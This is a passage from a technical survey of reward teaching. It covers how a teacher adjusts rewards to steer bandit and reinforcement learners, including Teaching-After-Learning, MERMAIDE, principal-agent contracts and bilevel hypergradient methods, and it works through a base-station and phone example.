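| Cost of the learning phase | 1,110 | 1,585 |
| Cost of the teaching phase | 930 | 25 |
| Base station's regret | 690 | 460 |

The total cost is about 3,650 and the total regret is about 1,140. If the base station happens to stop after epoch 1, these fall to about 920 and 300, because the learning phase is shorter and leaves fewer rewards of 1 to undo.

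Phone 2 accounts for almost half of the cost, although it preferred B from the start. Most of this comes from raising phone 2's rewards on A, which the base station does only to find out how bad A is for it.

### Large constants behind a logarithm

The next table compares TAL, assuming two epochs, with the other options for both phones together. The TAL figures are estimates, and the others are bounds on expected values.

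| Method | Cost, 10,000 rounds | Regret, 10,000 rounds | Cost, 100,000 rounds | Regret, 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | at least 2,290 | 0 | at least 24,700 |
| Known target, cut A to 0 | at most 250 | at most 100 | at most 310 | at most 125 |
| TAL | 3,650 | 1,140 | 5,250 | 1,670 |
| Replace rewards with the system-level reward | at least 5,000 | at most 590 | at least 50,000 | at most 740 |

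Making the run ten times as long raises TAL's cost by less than half, but it multiplies the cost of matching the system-level reward by ten. However, TAL's cost over 10,000 rounds is about 400 times ln T. In this example, not knowing the target makes the cost of teaching about 15 times as high.

Whether the adjustments are worthwhile depends on the length of the run. If one unit of adjustment counts as much as one unit of regret, TAL's combined loss over 10,000 rounds is about 4,790, which is more than the base station would lose by leaving the phones alone. Over 100,000 rounds, TAL loses about 6,920, while a base station that does nothing loses at least 24,700.

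TAL's growth rate is the best possible, but its constants may not be. After 100,000 rounds, the guarantee of 11 tries per arm implies a regret of only about 3 per phone, while TAL's is in the hundreds. Shi and colleagues leave a sharper lower bound as an open question and note that proving one is hard even for a known target.

### The theorem for UCB1 learners

For UCB1 learners, Shi and colleagues proved that TAL's regret is at most a constant multiple of the following expression, summed over all learners and all arms other than the target:

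Δ ln T / (μ M Δ_min²) + Δ ln T / μ²

Here Δ is the gap between the average rewards of the target and the other arm over all learners, Δ_min is the smallest such gap, and μ is the learner's own mean reward from the target. The left-hand term comes from undoing the warm start, and the right-hand term from teaching a known target. The cost has a similar bound, with an extra term for raising rewards to 1 during the learning phase.

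Summing the left-hand term over M learners cancels the M in its denominator, so the part of the total that comes from finding the target does not grow with the number of learners, while the part that comes from teaching it does.

The right-hand term has μ² in its denominator, so it is larger for learners that get less reward from the target. Within a group, Δ is the same for every learner, so the term is 100 times as large for a learner whose mean reward from the target is 0.05 as for one whose mean is 0.5. If a learner could get no reward from the target, the theorem would not apply, because the target would give the same reward as an arm whose rewards the teacher cuts to 0.

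*Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) finds a similar dependence in a related problem, where an attacker with a known target corrupts the past data that a UCB learner starts with. Part of the attacker's cost is proportional to ln T divided by the square of the margin between the target's score and the lowest possible reward.

The learning phase uses 1 as its constant mainly for the proof. UCB1's analysis relies on the target's score rarely falling below its true mean. Old rewards of 1 can only raise that score, whatever the true mean is. A smaller constant might lower the score, and the teacher does not know in advance how small the constant can safely be.

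In the two-phone example, a constant of 0 would work better than 1. Cutting all rewards to 0 for 3,170 rounds would cost about 3,650, more than raising them to 1. But A would then enter the teaching phase with an average of 0, and the phones would stop choosing it almost immediately. The total cost would be about the same as before, and the regret would fall from 1,140 to about 790. Shi and colleagues report that a constant of 0 gave reasonable results with UCB1 learners in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

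### Learners that explore at random

An ε-greedy learner chooses the arm with the highest average so far, except when it picks at random. In the version that Shi and colleagues study, the probability of a random pick is proportional to K/t, where t is the number of rounds so far.

For these learners they set the constant to 0 in both phases. In the learning phase every average is 0, so a learner that breaks ties at random tries all arms about equally often. In the teaching phase only the target can give a reward above 0. As soon as it does, it has the highest average, because every other average is still 0, and the learner then tries other arms only in its occasional random picks. Phone 1 would receive its first reward from B after two tries of B on average.

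Regret and cost are again logarithmic, but the proof requires a learner that breaks ties at random. A learner that always chose the first channel on its list in a tie would hardly ever try the others during the learning phase.

Shi and colleagues describe TAL as independent of the learner's strategy, since the teacher only changes rewards. They also prove a general theorem for any learner that explores enough when all rewards are equal and picks the wrong arms rarely enough after the warm start. But their proofs use a constant of 1 for UCB1 and 0 for ε-greedy, so to get the guarantee, the teacher has to know which kind of learner it has. They suggest looking for one constant that works for both.

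### Why Thompson sampling remains unproved

Thompson sampling, another widely used rule, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean reward. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest value. Shi and colleagues could not prove a bound for learners that use this rule, because constant rewards do not reliably make them explore evenly.

The reason comes from *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021), which studied learners facing two identical arms. UCB eventually divides its picks equally between them. So does Thompson sampling if both arms always give a reward of 0. If both always give a reward of 1, the share of picks that Thompson sampling gives to one arm is equally likely to end up at any value between 0 and 1, because an arm that is picked more often early on can keep being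 picked more often.

This could stall TAL, which waits until every learner has tried every arm often enough. If the shares of picks follow that distribution, there is a 20% chance that a phone gives one of the two channels less than a tenth of its picks. The phone would then need more than 15,850 rounds to try that channel 1,585 times.

Setting the constant to 0 avoids this problem in the learning phase and worked in experiments. How a Thompson sampling learner behaves after such a warm start is still unknown.

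### Teaching-While-Learning

TAL keeps encouraging learners to try every arm until it has identified the best one. If one arm is clearly bad and two others are nearly tied, the learners keep trying the bad arm until TAL can tell the other two apart. Those tries add regret, and for UCB1 learners they also add rewards of 1 that the teacher must later outweigh.

Teaching-While-Learning (TWL) drops arms one at a time. The teacher keeps a list of active arms, which at first includes all of them. At the end of each epoch, it removes every arm whose upper estimate is below the lower estimate of some other active arm. Until the next check, it adjusts rewards as follows:

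- It cuts the rewards of arms that are no longer on the list to 0.
- It raises the rewards of active arms to 1 while there are at least two of them.
- Once only one arm is left, it stops adjusting that arm's rewards.

With UCB1 learners, the left-hand term of the regret bound changes from Δ ln T / (μ M Δ_min²) to ln T / (μ M Δ), so each arm's contribution no longer depends on the smallest gap. For an arm with a gap of 0.4 when the smallest gap is 0.1, the new term is 16 times smaller. For the arm with the smallest gap, the term is unchanged. The term for teaching each learner the target, Δ ln T / μ², also stays the same.

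With only two arms, removing one leaves the other as the target, so TWL does the same as TAL and would not help with the two phones.

Shi and colleagues write that TWL strictly outperforms TAL with UCB1 learners. They prove only that TWL has a better upper bound, and they say it is unclear whether that bound is as low as possible.

### Experiments with five learners

Shi and colleagues tested both methods on a fixed problem with five learners and five arms over 50,000 rounds. The mean rewards were:

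| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Learner 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Learner 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Learner 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Learner 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Arm 5 is the target, and learners 3 and 5 already prefer it. If left alone, the other three would settle on different arms, and the teacher would lose about 0.6 per round in total.

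With UCB1 learners, both methods led the learners to arm 5, and TWL had lower regret and cost than TAL. Guessing a target kept the cost low but produced nearly linear regret, while matching the system-level reward kept regret low but had a high cost.

The epoch formula explains TWL's advantage. The smallest gap is 0.1, so TAL will usually stop after epoch 3. By then each learner has tried each arm about 3,220 times, which takes about 16,100 rounds, or a third of the run. TWL can usually drop arms 1 and 2 after about 150 tries each and arm 3 after about 770, so it identifies the target after roughly 7,700 rounds. The theory only guarantees that TAL stops by the end of epoch 4, which would take about 65,000 rounds, longer than the experiment.

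With ε-greedy learners, TWL did better with constants of 1 and 0 than with zeros throughout, although only the version with zeros has a proof. Shi and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected and do not explain it. With Thompson sampling learners, a constant of 1 in the learning phase made results highly unstable, as Kalvit and Zeevi's work would suggest. TAL with zeros throughout was stable and competitive.

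They also tried a mixed group of two UCB1 learners, two ε-greedy learners and one Thompson sampling learner, and TAL and TWL still guided the group to the target. On 100 random problems of the same size, with every mean drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both methods again kept regret and cost moderate, while each simple plan did badly on either regret or cost.

In the journal version, *Reward Teaching for Federated Multiarmed Bandits* (2023), Shi, Xiong and colleagues added a test based on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They randomly divided the users and the films into 15 groups each. Each group of users became a learner, each group of films became an arm, and the average ratings determined the rewards. Five learners used each of the three rules. TAL and TWL guided them to the film group with the highest average rating with a reasonable total amount of reward adjustment. The ratings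 came from real people, but the learners were programs running standard bandit rules, so the test does not show how people would respond to adjusted rewards.

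## 2023 to 2025: unfamiliar learners and payments that may never end

The guarantees for Teaching-After-Learning hold only if the teacher knows which rule its learners use, but a base station may not know which rule a phone's maker built in. From 2023, several groups studied teachers that face unfamiliar learners, often giving the teacher its goal to simplify the problem. Many also treated adjustments as payments to the learner that cannot be negative, which can force the teacher to keep paying for as long as the teaching lasts.

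### MERMAIDE: practising on other learners

*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) trains a teacher to handle bandit learners it has not encountered before. The teacher knows from the start which arm it is meant to steer the learner towards. It sees which arms the learner picks, but not the learner's original rewards or its learning rule.

The teacher consists of two neural networks, both with a memory of earlier rounds. One predicts the learner's next pick, and the other uses this prediction to choose an adjustment. Banerjee and colleagues train the second network by meta-learning, which looks for a policy that adapts quickly to a new learner:

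1. The teacher copies its current policy and tries the copy on one training learner.
2. It updates the copy using the results.
3. It tries the updated copy on the same learner, restarted with an empty history.
4. After repeating this with every training learner, it changes the original policy so that future copies will do better once updated.

In each round, the teacher chooses an adjustment of 0, 0.5 or 1 before the learner acts. It adds this amount to the preferred arm's reward and subtracts it from every other arm's. The teacher's score is the number of times the learner picks the preferred arm, minus α times the total size of the adjustments. The penalty for an adjustment is the same whichever arm the learner picks, so the teacher has to learn when to stop making them.

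The timing of adjustments also matters. In one illustration, the learner's two best arms had mean rewards of 0.84 and 0.82, and the teacher preferred the 0.82 arm. Making twenty adjustments in the first 20 rounds worked better than spreading them evenly over 200, especially with learners that explored little. A UCB learner explores mostly at the start, so late adjustments have to outweigh a longer history.

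In the main experiments, each learner chose among ten arms for 200 rounds. Banerjee and colleagues varied β, the weight on the learner's uncertainty bonus. The table gives scores for teachers that had practised only on UCB learners with β = 0.17. All the trained teachers had one practice episode with each new learner, except where noted in the table.

| Teacher | β = 0.17 | β = 0.42 | β = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
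| No adjustments | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 119 | 98 | 77 |
| Meta-learning only | 133 | 107 | 77 |
| Prediction network only | 123 | 100 | 75 |
| MERMAIDE | 154 | 129 | 87 |
| MERMAIDE without the practice episode | 148 | 120 | 89 |

The practice episode requires a learner that can start over, which a phone in service cannot do. Skipping the episode made little difference in these three cases but lowered the score from 129 to 103 at β = 0.5. Scores also fell as learners explored more. UCB1 corresponds to a β of about 1.41, more than twice the highest value tested, so phones that run it would probably be harder to teach.

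Results were mixed when the new learners used a different rule. After training on UCB learners, MERMAIDE scored 103 with ε-greedy learners that picked at random 10% of the time, compared with 91 for the prediction network alone. When they picked at random 40% of the time, it scored 8, compared with 28 for the prediction network and 9 for no teaching. Training on ε-greedy learners transferred better to UCB learners than the reverse. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the teacher copes with learners that are no more random than the ones it trained on.

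### A list of possible learning rules

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, give the teacher a finite list of learning rules and assume that the learners follow one of them. The teacher knows the goal and the game, including every learner's rewards, but not which rule the learners follow. It can practise on simulations of every rule, but it gets only one run with the real learners and cannot reset them.

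A learner is Markovian if its next policy depends only on its current policy and the rewards, including any payment:

next policy = f(current policy, task reward + payment)

Here f is the learning rule, which may involve chance. One example is natural policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that do better than the learner's average and lowers that of the rest. UCB1 does not fit the definition if "policy" means only the arm it is about to pick, because its next pick also depends on how often it has tried each arm.

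The steering gap is the difference between the highest possible goal score and the score of the learners' final policy. The steering cost is the expected total payment to the learners. Unlike regret, the gap does not depend on how well the learners did before the end.

The teacher's strategy must depend on history because the current policy does not reveal the rule. Suppose a learner chooses the desired action 40% of the time. If the last payment raised this from 20%, the learner is fast and may need little more, but if the same payment raised it from 39%, the learner is slow. A teacher that looked only at the current 40% would have to treat both learners alike. In the teaching MDP, history stands in for the learner's hidden state, whereas here the teacher sees the learner's policy and uses history to identify the rule. If the list of possible rules is short, the teacher can summarise the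 history as a probability for each rule.

### What the list guarantees

Huang and colleagues choose the strategy that maximises the average, over all rules on the list, of

w × (goal score of the final policy) − (steering cost)

where w is the weight on reaching the goal. They prove that no other strategy can improve the gap or the cost under one rule without making either of them worse under some rule.

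They also bound the gap under the worst rule. Suppose the list has n rules and some strategy keeps the gap below ε/n under each. If w is large enough, the best strategy's gap is at most slightly above ε, whichever rule is true. The factor n appears because the teacher maximises an average over the rules, and a strategy with a small average gap can still have a gap n times that average under one rule.

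Such strategies exist for some learners. For natural policy gradient with a known rule, the teacher can make the gap as small as it likes, given enough steps and large enough payments. If the rule is unknown, it is enough that the teacher can identify it early with high probability and still reach the goal in the remaining steps. The theorems that prove this do not guarantee that a neural network will find such a strategy.

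Huang and colleagues tested the approach on the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or gather. Each receives 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter receives 0 and the gatherer receives 4. Without payments, the learners often end up gathering. The list had two rules, with average learning rates of 0.7 (slow) and 1.0 (fast). Success meant a gap of at most 0.01.

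| Strategy | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Uses history | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Using history saved about a quarter of the cost with fast learners, but it failed with 13% of the slow ones. If reaching the goal matters most, the teacher would do better to treat every learner as slow.

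In another test, each of ten learners could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Some types learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold, which prolonged the teaching. Below the threshold they behaved like ordinary learners, so the teacher could identify them only by paying enough to trigger the slowdown. A teacher trained to explore in order to identify types got nearly all the learners right within 30 steps, while random exploration took more than 300. The trained teacher then steered the learners almost as well as a teacher that knew their types in advance.

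### When payments can fade away

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes much less about how learners update. It requires only that each learner's average regret, including payments, tends to zero and that the teacher knows a bound on that regret. In the basic version, the teacher also knows the game and the target.

No fixed total budget is enough for every game. If the learners start in a bad equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its action alone, they incur no regret by staying. They can move whenever the teacher pays them to and go back when the budget runs out.

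However, the average payment per round can tend to zero if the target is an equilibrium. If the stag hunt rewards are divided by 5, hunting together earns each player 1. Suppose the teacher promises to pay 1 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting then earns 1 whatever the other player does, while gathering earns at most 0.8. Once both players hunt, the teacher no longer has to pay.

In some games the promise only makes the target action as good as the alternatives, so the teacher also pays a small bonus for choosing it. For two learners with regret of at most √T over T rounds, the bonus in the theorem is about 0.28 per round for 10,000 rounds and 0.09 for a million. The average payment per round and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), up to a constant, so the total payment grows no faster than T^(3/4).

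If the target is not an equilibrium, at least one player would gain by leaving it even when everyone else stays, so the teacher has to keep compensating that player. Zhang, Farina and colleagues cite Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2004 observation that only equilibria can be sustained without actually paying out.

They also cover a teacher that knows its objective but not which equilibrium is best. It can compute the best equilibrium while steering the learners towards it, with payments and errors that shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6). This teacher recommends actions to the players and sees their complete strategies. It also knows the game, so it can find the target by computation, whereas the base station needs data.

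### Large populations in an unknown game

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) also studies a teacher that does not know the best behaviour in advance. A mean-field game (MFG) has very many interchangeable learners, and each one's reward can depend on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions. The teacher has a score for every distribution but does not know how actions lead from one state to the next, so it must discover which distributions are possible before it can know which is best.

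It does this by optimistic exploration:

1. The teacher keeps a set of models that fit the data so far.
2. It picks the model and policy that together promise the highest score.
3. It pays the learners to follow that policy, and observes a randomly chosen learner in each round.
4. When it has twice as much data about some action in some state, it updates the set and may choose a new policy.

Either the chosen policy is good, or the learners' attempts to follow it show why the model was wrong. The doubling rule keeps the number of target changes proportional to the logarithm of T. The learners must also have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just overall, so that they respond when the target changes.

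If the learners have no rewards of their own, the total steering gap and total cost over T rounds both grow more slowly than T. For learners that use a standard gradient method, the rate is about T^(3/4). The payments shrink as the population gets closer to the target policy.

If learners have their own rewards, the desired behaviour may not be an equilibrium. The teacher then adds a top-up that makes all actions about equally rewarding, and uses further payments to steer learners towards the desired behaviour. Widmer and colleagues prove that the total of these further payments grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but the top-up continues in every round.

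With a highest possible reward of 1, phone 1's top-up would average 0.2 on channel A and 0.5 on channel B. Keeping the phone on B for 10,000 rounds would require top-ups totalling about 5,000. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that schemes with smaller total payments may exist. In this example, a payment slightly above 0.3 for each use of B would be enough, and the total would be a little over 3,000.

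No scheme that only adds rewards can do much better. By always using A, phone 1 would earn at least 0.8 per round on average. On B it earns 0.5 plus whatever the teacher pays. If the phone has low regret, then

total payment ≥ 0.3 × (rounds on B) − (phone 1's regret)

Since regret grows more slowly than time, the total payment has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds on B.

### Why bandit teachers can stop paying

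This is compatible with the logarithmic cost that Shi and colleagues proved for bandits, where the target can also be an arm that the learner likes less. Their teacher can lower the rewards of the wrong arms, so it incurs a cost only when a learner picks one, which happens less and less often. A teacher limited to payments has to make B look better instead, so it pays again each time the learner uses B.

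| Teacher | Which rewards it changes | Can it lower them? | Cost once learners behave as desired | Growth of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, teaching phase | Those of wrong arms | Yes | None | ln T |
| Zhang, Farina and colleagues, target is an equilibrium | Those of the target action | No | A bonus that is smaller in longer runs | At most about T^(3/4) |
| Widmer and colleagues, learners without their own rewards | Those of all actions | No | Shrinks towards zero | About T^(3/4) |
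| Widmer and colleagues, learners with their own rewards | Those of all actions | No | The top-up | T |

The teacher's right to lower rewards is a strong assumption. A base station can reduce a phone's bandwidth, but a seller or worker who can leave may not accept fines. Economists call the rule that payments cannot be negative "limited liability".

### Learners that see the offer first

So far, learners have mostly had to find out by experience what the teacher rewards. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the teacher instead shows the learner a contract in each state, listing a non-negative payment for every possible outcome. The learner then chooses an action, and the teacher sees the outcome but not necessarily the action.

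In the last step of one of their examples, the learner can make an effort that costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or do nothing and succeed 10% of the time. A success is worth about 1.56 to the teacher. If the teacher pays b for success, effort is worthwhile for the learner when 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. At b = 1, the expected payment is 0.9. If the teacher could see the effort, it could pay 0.8 for it, which is 0.1 less.

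When the contract problem is known, the teacher can plan its contracts and does not need to outweigh old rewards in the learner's history. Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the learner's best response to the current contracts and finding the teacher's best contracts given that response. In a task with T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium after at most T + 1 repetitions. There, the teacher's contract is its best choice in every state, so the teacher never relies on threats it would not want to carry out.

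The proof works backwards. The first repetition settles the final step, the next settles the step before it, and so on. The proof assumes each repetition finds exact solutions. With neural networks, a payment slightly too low can make the learner choose a different action, so the theory allows for small extra payments as a safety margin.

They tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two learners collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each receives a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Without a teacher, they take each other's coins. The teacher's objective was to maximise their combined reward, and it had to discover which behaviour achieved this. It matched the total reward of fully cooperative learners with payments equal to just over 30% of that total. Paying the same amount as a constant share of the combined reward worked much less well.

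The teacher had access to the learners' value estimates during training. New learners, trained from scratch under its contracts, then followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. Payments continued throughout, as the theory would suggest.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient payment

A learner that sees the offer and knows its own mean rewards reveals its price quickly. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) uses binary search to find it. For example, when the base station offers phone 1 payments for using B, the phone accepts 0.5, refuses 0.25 and accepts 0.375, so its price lies between 0.25 and 0.375. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the search takes 14 rounds per channel. After that, the teacher offers the price it found plus a tiny margin.

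Teaching-After-Learning needs hundreds or thousands of rounds in the same example. Phone 1's price is 0.3 in every round, but the base station gains only 0.25 when the phone moves from A to B. If payment and system-level reward count equally, it is best to leave phone 1 on A, so the target depends on the price of teaching it.

Regret in this line of research compares the teacher's reward, after subtracting payments, with that of a teacher that knows the best incentives from the start, so a teacher can have low regret and still pay forever. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) considers learners that must estimate their own rewards and sometimes explore regardless of the offer. With K arms over T rounds, the teacher's worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as √(KT), because even a teacher that knew every price would still have to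 find out which arm was best. The logarithmic bounds for bandits are consistent with this because they hold for a fixed gap between arms, whereas the worst-case gap shrinks as T grows.

Binary search can fail when different types of learner arrive in an arbitrary order. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best offer is an unknown number between 0.70 and 0.71. That offer earns the teacher at least 0.416 per round. A slightly lower offer attracts nobody, and a slightly higher one is also accepted by learners who would have chosen another useful arm without payment. In both cases the teacher earns at most 0.3. The search keeps getting closer to the best offer, but only the exact number works, so regret grows in proportion to time.

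Liu and colleagues show that the teacher can avoid this in two cases when it pays for one arm at a time. If the teacher knows how each type responds to every offer, but not which type has arrived, regret grows roughly as √T. If it does not know these responses, but they change only gradually with the offer, regret grows as T^(2/3). Making the run ten times as long multiplies these bounds by about 3.2 and 4.6, whereas regret proportional to time would grow tenfold.

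All these learners respond to the current offer without considering how their response will affect later offers. If phone 1 were strategic, it would refuse 0.375, even though that is more than it needs, to make the base station conclude that it needs more. It would give up 0.075 now and gain at least that much in every later round. If the phone discounts future rewards by 0.9 per round, those gains are worth at least about 0.68 now.

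*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) reduces this incentive with delays. If the base station waited 50 more rounds before using the phone's answer, the gains from refusing would be worth less than 0.004, and accepting would be better. The paper's learners also have private information that they can misreport, and the teacher sees only those reports and its own rewards. Even so, the teacher's regret grows only about as fast as √T. The result requires learners to discount the future, because a perfectly patient learner would lose nothing by waiting.

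## 2024 to 2026: convergence proofs for rewards tuned to the learner's response

ReLara's teacher revises its rewards while the learner is still training, and nobody has proved that the two converge. Researchers have proved more about a simpler problem, in which the teacher fixes a reward function, lets the learner finish training, scores only the final policy, and then looks for a better reward function.

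This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another one inside it:

- In the inner problem, the teacher's reward parameters x are fixed. The learner finds the policy π*(x) that earns the most task reward plus bonus.
- In the outer problem, the teacher chooses x to maximise F(x, π*(x)), which measures how well that policy serves the teacher's own goal.

The parameters x can be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. Bahrpeyma traces the approach to 2010 work that improved reward parameters by gradient ascent, and to learned "intrinsic" rewards in 2018. Gradient ascent estimates how a small change in x would affect the score, then moves x in the direction that raises the score.

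Suppose the base station subtracts x from phone 1's mean reward on channel A, and each unit of adjustment costs it 0.2. If the phone's final policy uses A for a share p of rounds, the base station's average score per round is

F = 0.70 − 0.25p − 0.2xp

### Making the learner's response smooth

A phone that learns an exactly optimal policy uses A when the cut is below 0.3 and B when it is above. At exactly 0.3, any mixture of the two is optimal. Below 0.3, a slightly larger cut costs more but leaves the phone on A, so the gradient never points towards a cut large enough to switch it to B.

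Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds τ times the policy's entropy to the learner's objective, where entropy is a measure of randomness and τ sets its weight. The phone now has exactly one best policy for each x, and its share of A changes smoothly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.3 − x)/τ))

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy is also unique in tasks with many states, if the learner can start in any state. As τ shrinks to zero, this policy approaches the most random of the policies that are optimal without regularisation.

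However, the learner is now solving a slightly different problem. With τ at 0.1, phone 1 would use B about 5% of the time even without a teacher. Zeng and colleagues found that rewards tuned for a fixed τ can be poor for the original problem, so their main algorithm gradually reduces τ.

### The hypergradient

A change in x affects the teacher's score directly and through the learner's policy. If θ stands for the parameters of that policy, the total effect is

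dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂θ) × (dθ/dx)

Researchers call this the hypergradient. For phone 1, with τ at 0.1, it has these values:

| Cut x | Share of A | Score | Direct effect | Effect through the policy | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.462 | −0.191 | 0.113 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 0.462 | −0.176 | 0.283 | 0.107 |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 0.545 | −0.100 | 0.775 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.658 | −0.024 | 0.367 | 0.344 |
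| 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.697 | −0.001 | 0.027 | 0.026 |

The direct effect is negative because a larger cut takes more from the base station's score. When the cut is zero, this direct effect outweighs the effect through the policy, because the phone's policy favours A so strongly that a tiny cut barely changes its behaviour. A base station that started at zero and followed the gradient would therefore stay at zero, although a cut of 0.8 would raise its score from 0.46 to 0.70.

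Phone 1 has a formula for p, so dθ/dx is easy to find. For most learners, the teacher has to deduce it from the fact that learning has finished. At the learner's best policy, no small change in θ improves its own objective J, so ∂J/∂θ is zero. This must still hold after a small change in x, once the learner has adapted:

∂²J/∂θ∂x + (∂²J/∂θ²) × (dθ/dx) = 0

Rearranging gives

dθ/dx = −(∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ × ∂²J/∂θ∂x

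The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²J/∂θ², has an entry for every pair of the learner's parameters, so a small network with 10,000 parameters gives 100 million entries. The teacher needs the inverse of this matrix but can only estimate its entries from noisy samples of experience.

### Learning how to use a designer's bonus

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a bonus that a designer has already written. Their teacher learns how much weight to give it in each situation, and the weight can be negative. They approximate the learner's response in three ways:

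- They give the weights to the policy network as an extra input, so that the teacher can differentiate the policy with respect to them.
- They differentiate through the learner's latest update only.
- They also carry forward the effects of earlier updates.

In one test, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and the bonus penalised it for straightening the pole. Learners that simply added this bonus to their reward did badly throughout. The two methods that differentiate through the learner's updates gave the bonus negative weights, which turned the penalty into a reward, and they kept the pole up for about 180 steps.

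A single weight for the whole task worked even better in this test, because the bonus was wrong everywhere. When Hu and colleagues made the bonus helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left, separate weights did best.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) also lets the teacher reweight the task reward and add a term of its own. Its method, BARFI, uses the hypergradient but approximates the Hessian's effect without storing the matrix, so memory and computation grow linearly with the number of parameters. BARFI also penalises a high discount factor, which favours rewards that work for a learner that looks only a short way ahead, much like Laud and DeJong's short reward horizon.

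Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with two simpler ways of using the same bonus:

| Method | Pole, good advice | Pole, bad advice | Car, good advice | Car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Add the bonus directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Put the bonus in potential-based form | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The potential-based version failed with good advice and succeeded with bad advice. Suppose every recommended action has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99. A learner that always follows the advice then receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step, so the advice acts as a small penalty. The 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state, but at least three of the four bonuses depended on the learner's action, so those failures are not evidence against ordinary potential-based shaping.

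Their proof about ordinary potentials is more relevant. It concerns policy-gradient learners, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards. A potential-based bonus doesn't change such a learner's average update, but it can make individual updates noisier, which can slow learning.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Zeng and colleagues estimate the hypergradient by training two learners at once. One maximises the usual regularised reward, and the other maximises the same reward plus a small weight w times the teacher's score. The difference between the two shows how readily the learner's policy moves in the direction that raises the teacher's score.

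For phone 1 with a cut of 0.3 and w = 0.01, the ordinary learner uses A in 50% of rounds and the other learner uses it in 49.225%. Dividing the difference of 0.00775 by w gives 0.775, the effect through the policy in the table above. The calculation needs only first derivatives.

Such a small difference is hard to measure. If the teacher estimated the two shares from separate samples, it would need about 830,000 picks from each learner to reduce the standard error to 10% of the difference. In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) evaluate both policies on the same experience, reweighted to allow for the policies' different probabilities of producing it. In the phone example, this would reduce the number of picks needed to about 100.

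*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) avoids the comparison. With entropy regularisation, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value. The formula for phone 1 is an example. To find how this policy changes with x, the teacher needs to know how each Q-value changes with x. It can learn this in much the same way as it would learn ordinary Q-values, using the derivative of the reward with respect to x in place of the reward.

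This also reduces the amount of data needed. Let ε be the largest acceptable value of the squared hypergradient. An earlier method from Gaur and colleagues (2025) needed about 1/ε updates. Making its approximation more accurate also amplified the noise, so each update needed about 1/ε² samples, for a total of 1/ε³. Saxena and colleagues remove this trade-off, so each update needs only 1/ε samples and the total falls to 1/ε².

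### Learners with constraints

A learner may also have to keep some cost within a limit, for safety or to save resources. Its best policy may then not be unique, and may change abruptly with x. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) therefore score the policy that a particular learning algorithm returns, averaged over the randomness of training.

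To find the gradient of that score, they replace every reward with a random one that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.8 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. The teacher's parameters x now affect training only through these probabilities, so the teacher does not have to differentiate the learner's updates. It runs the whole training process, scores the result, and changes x to make the random rewards from successful runs more likely.

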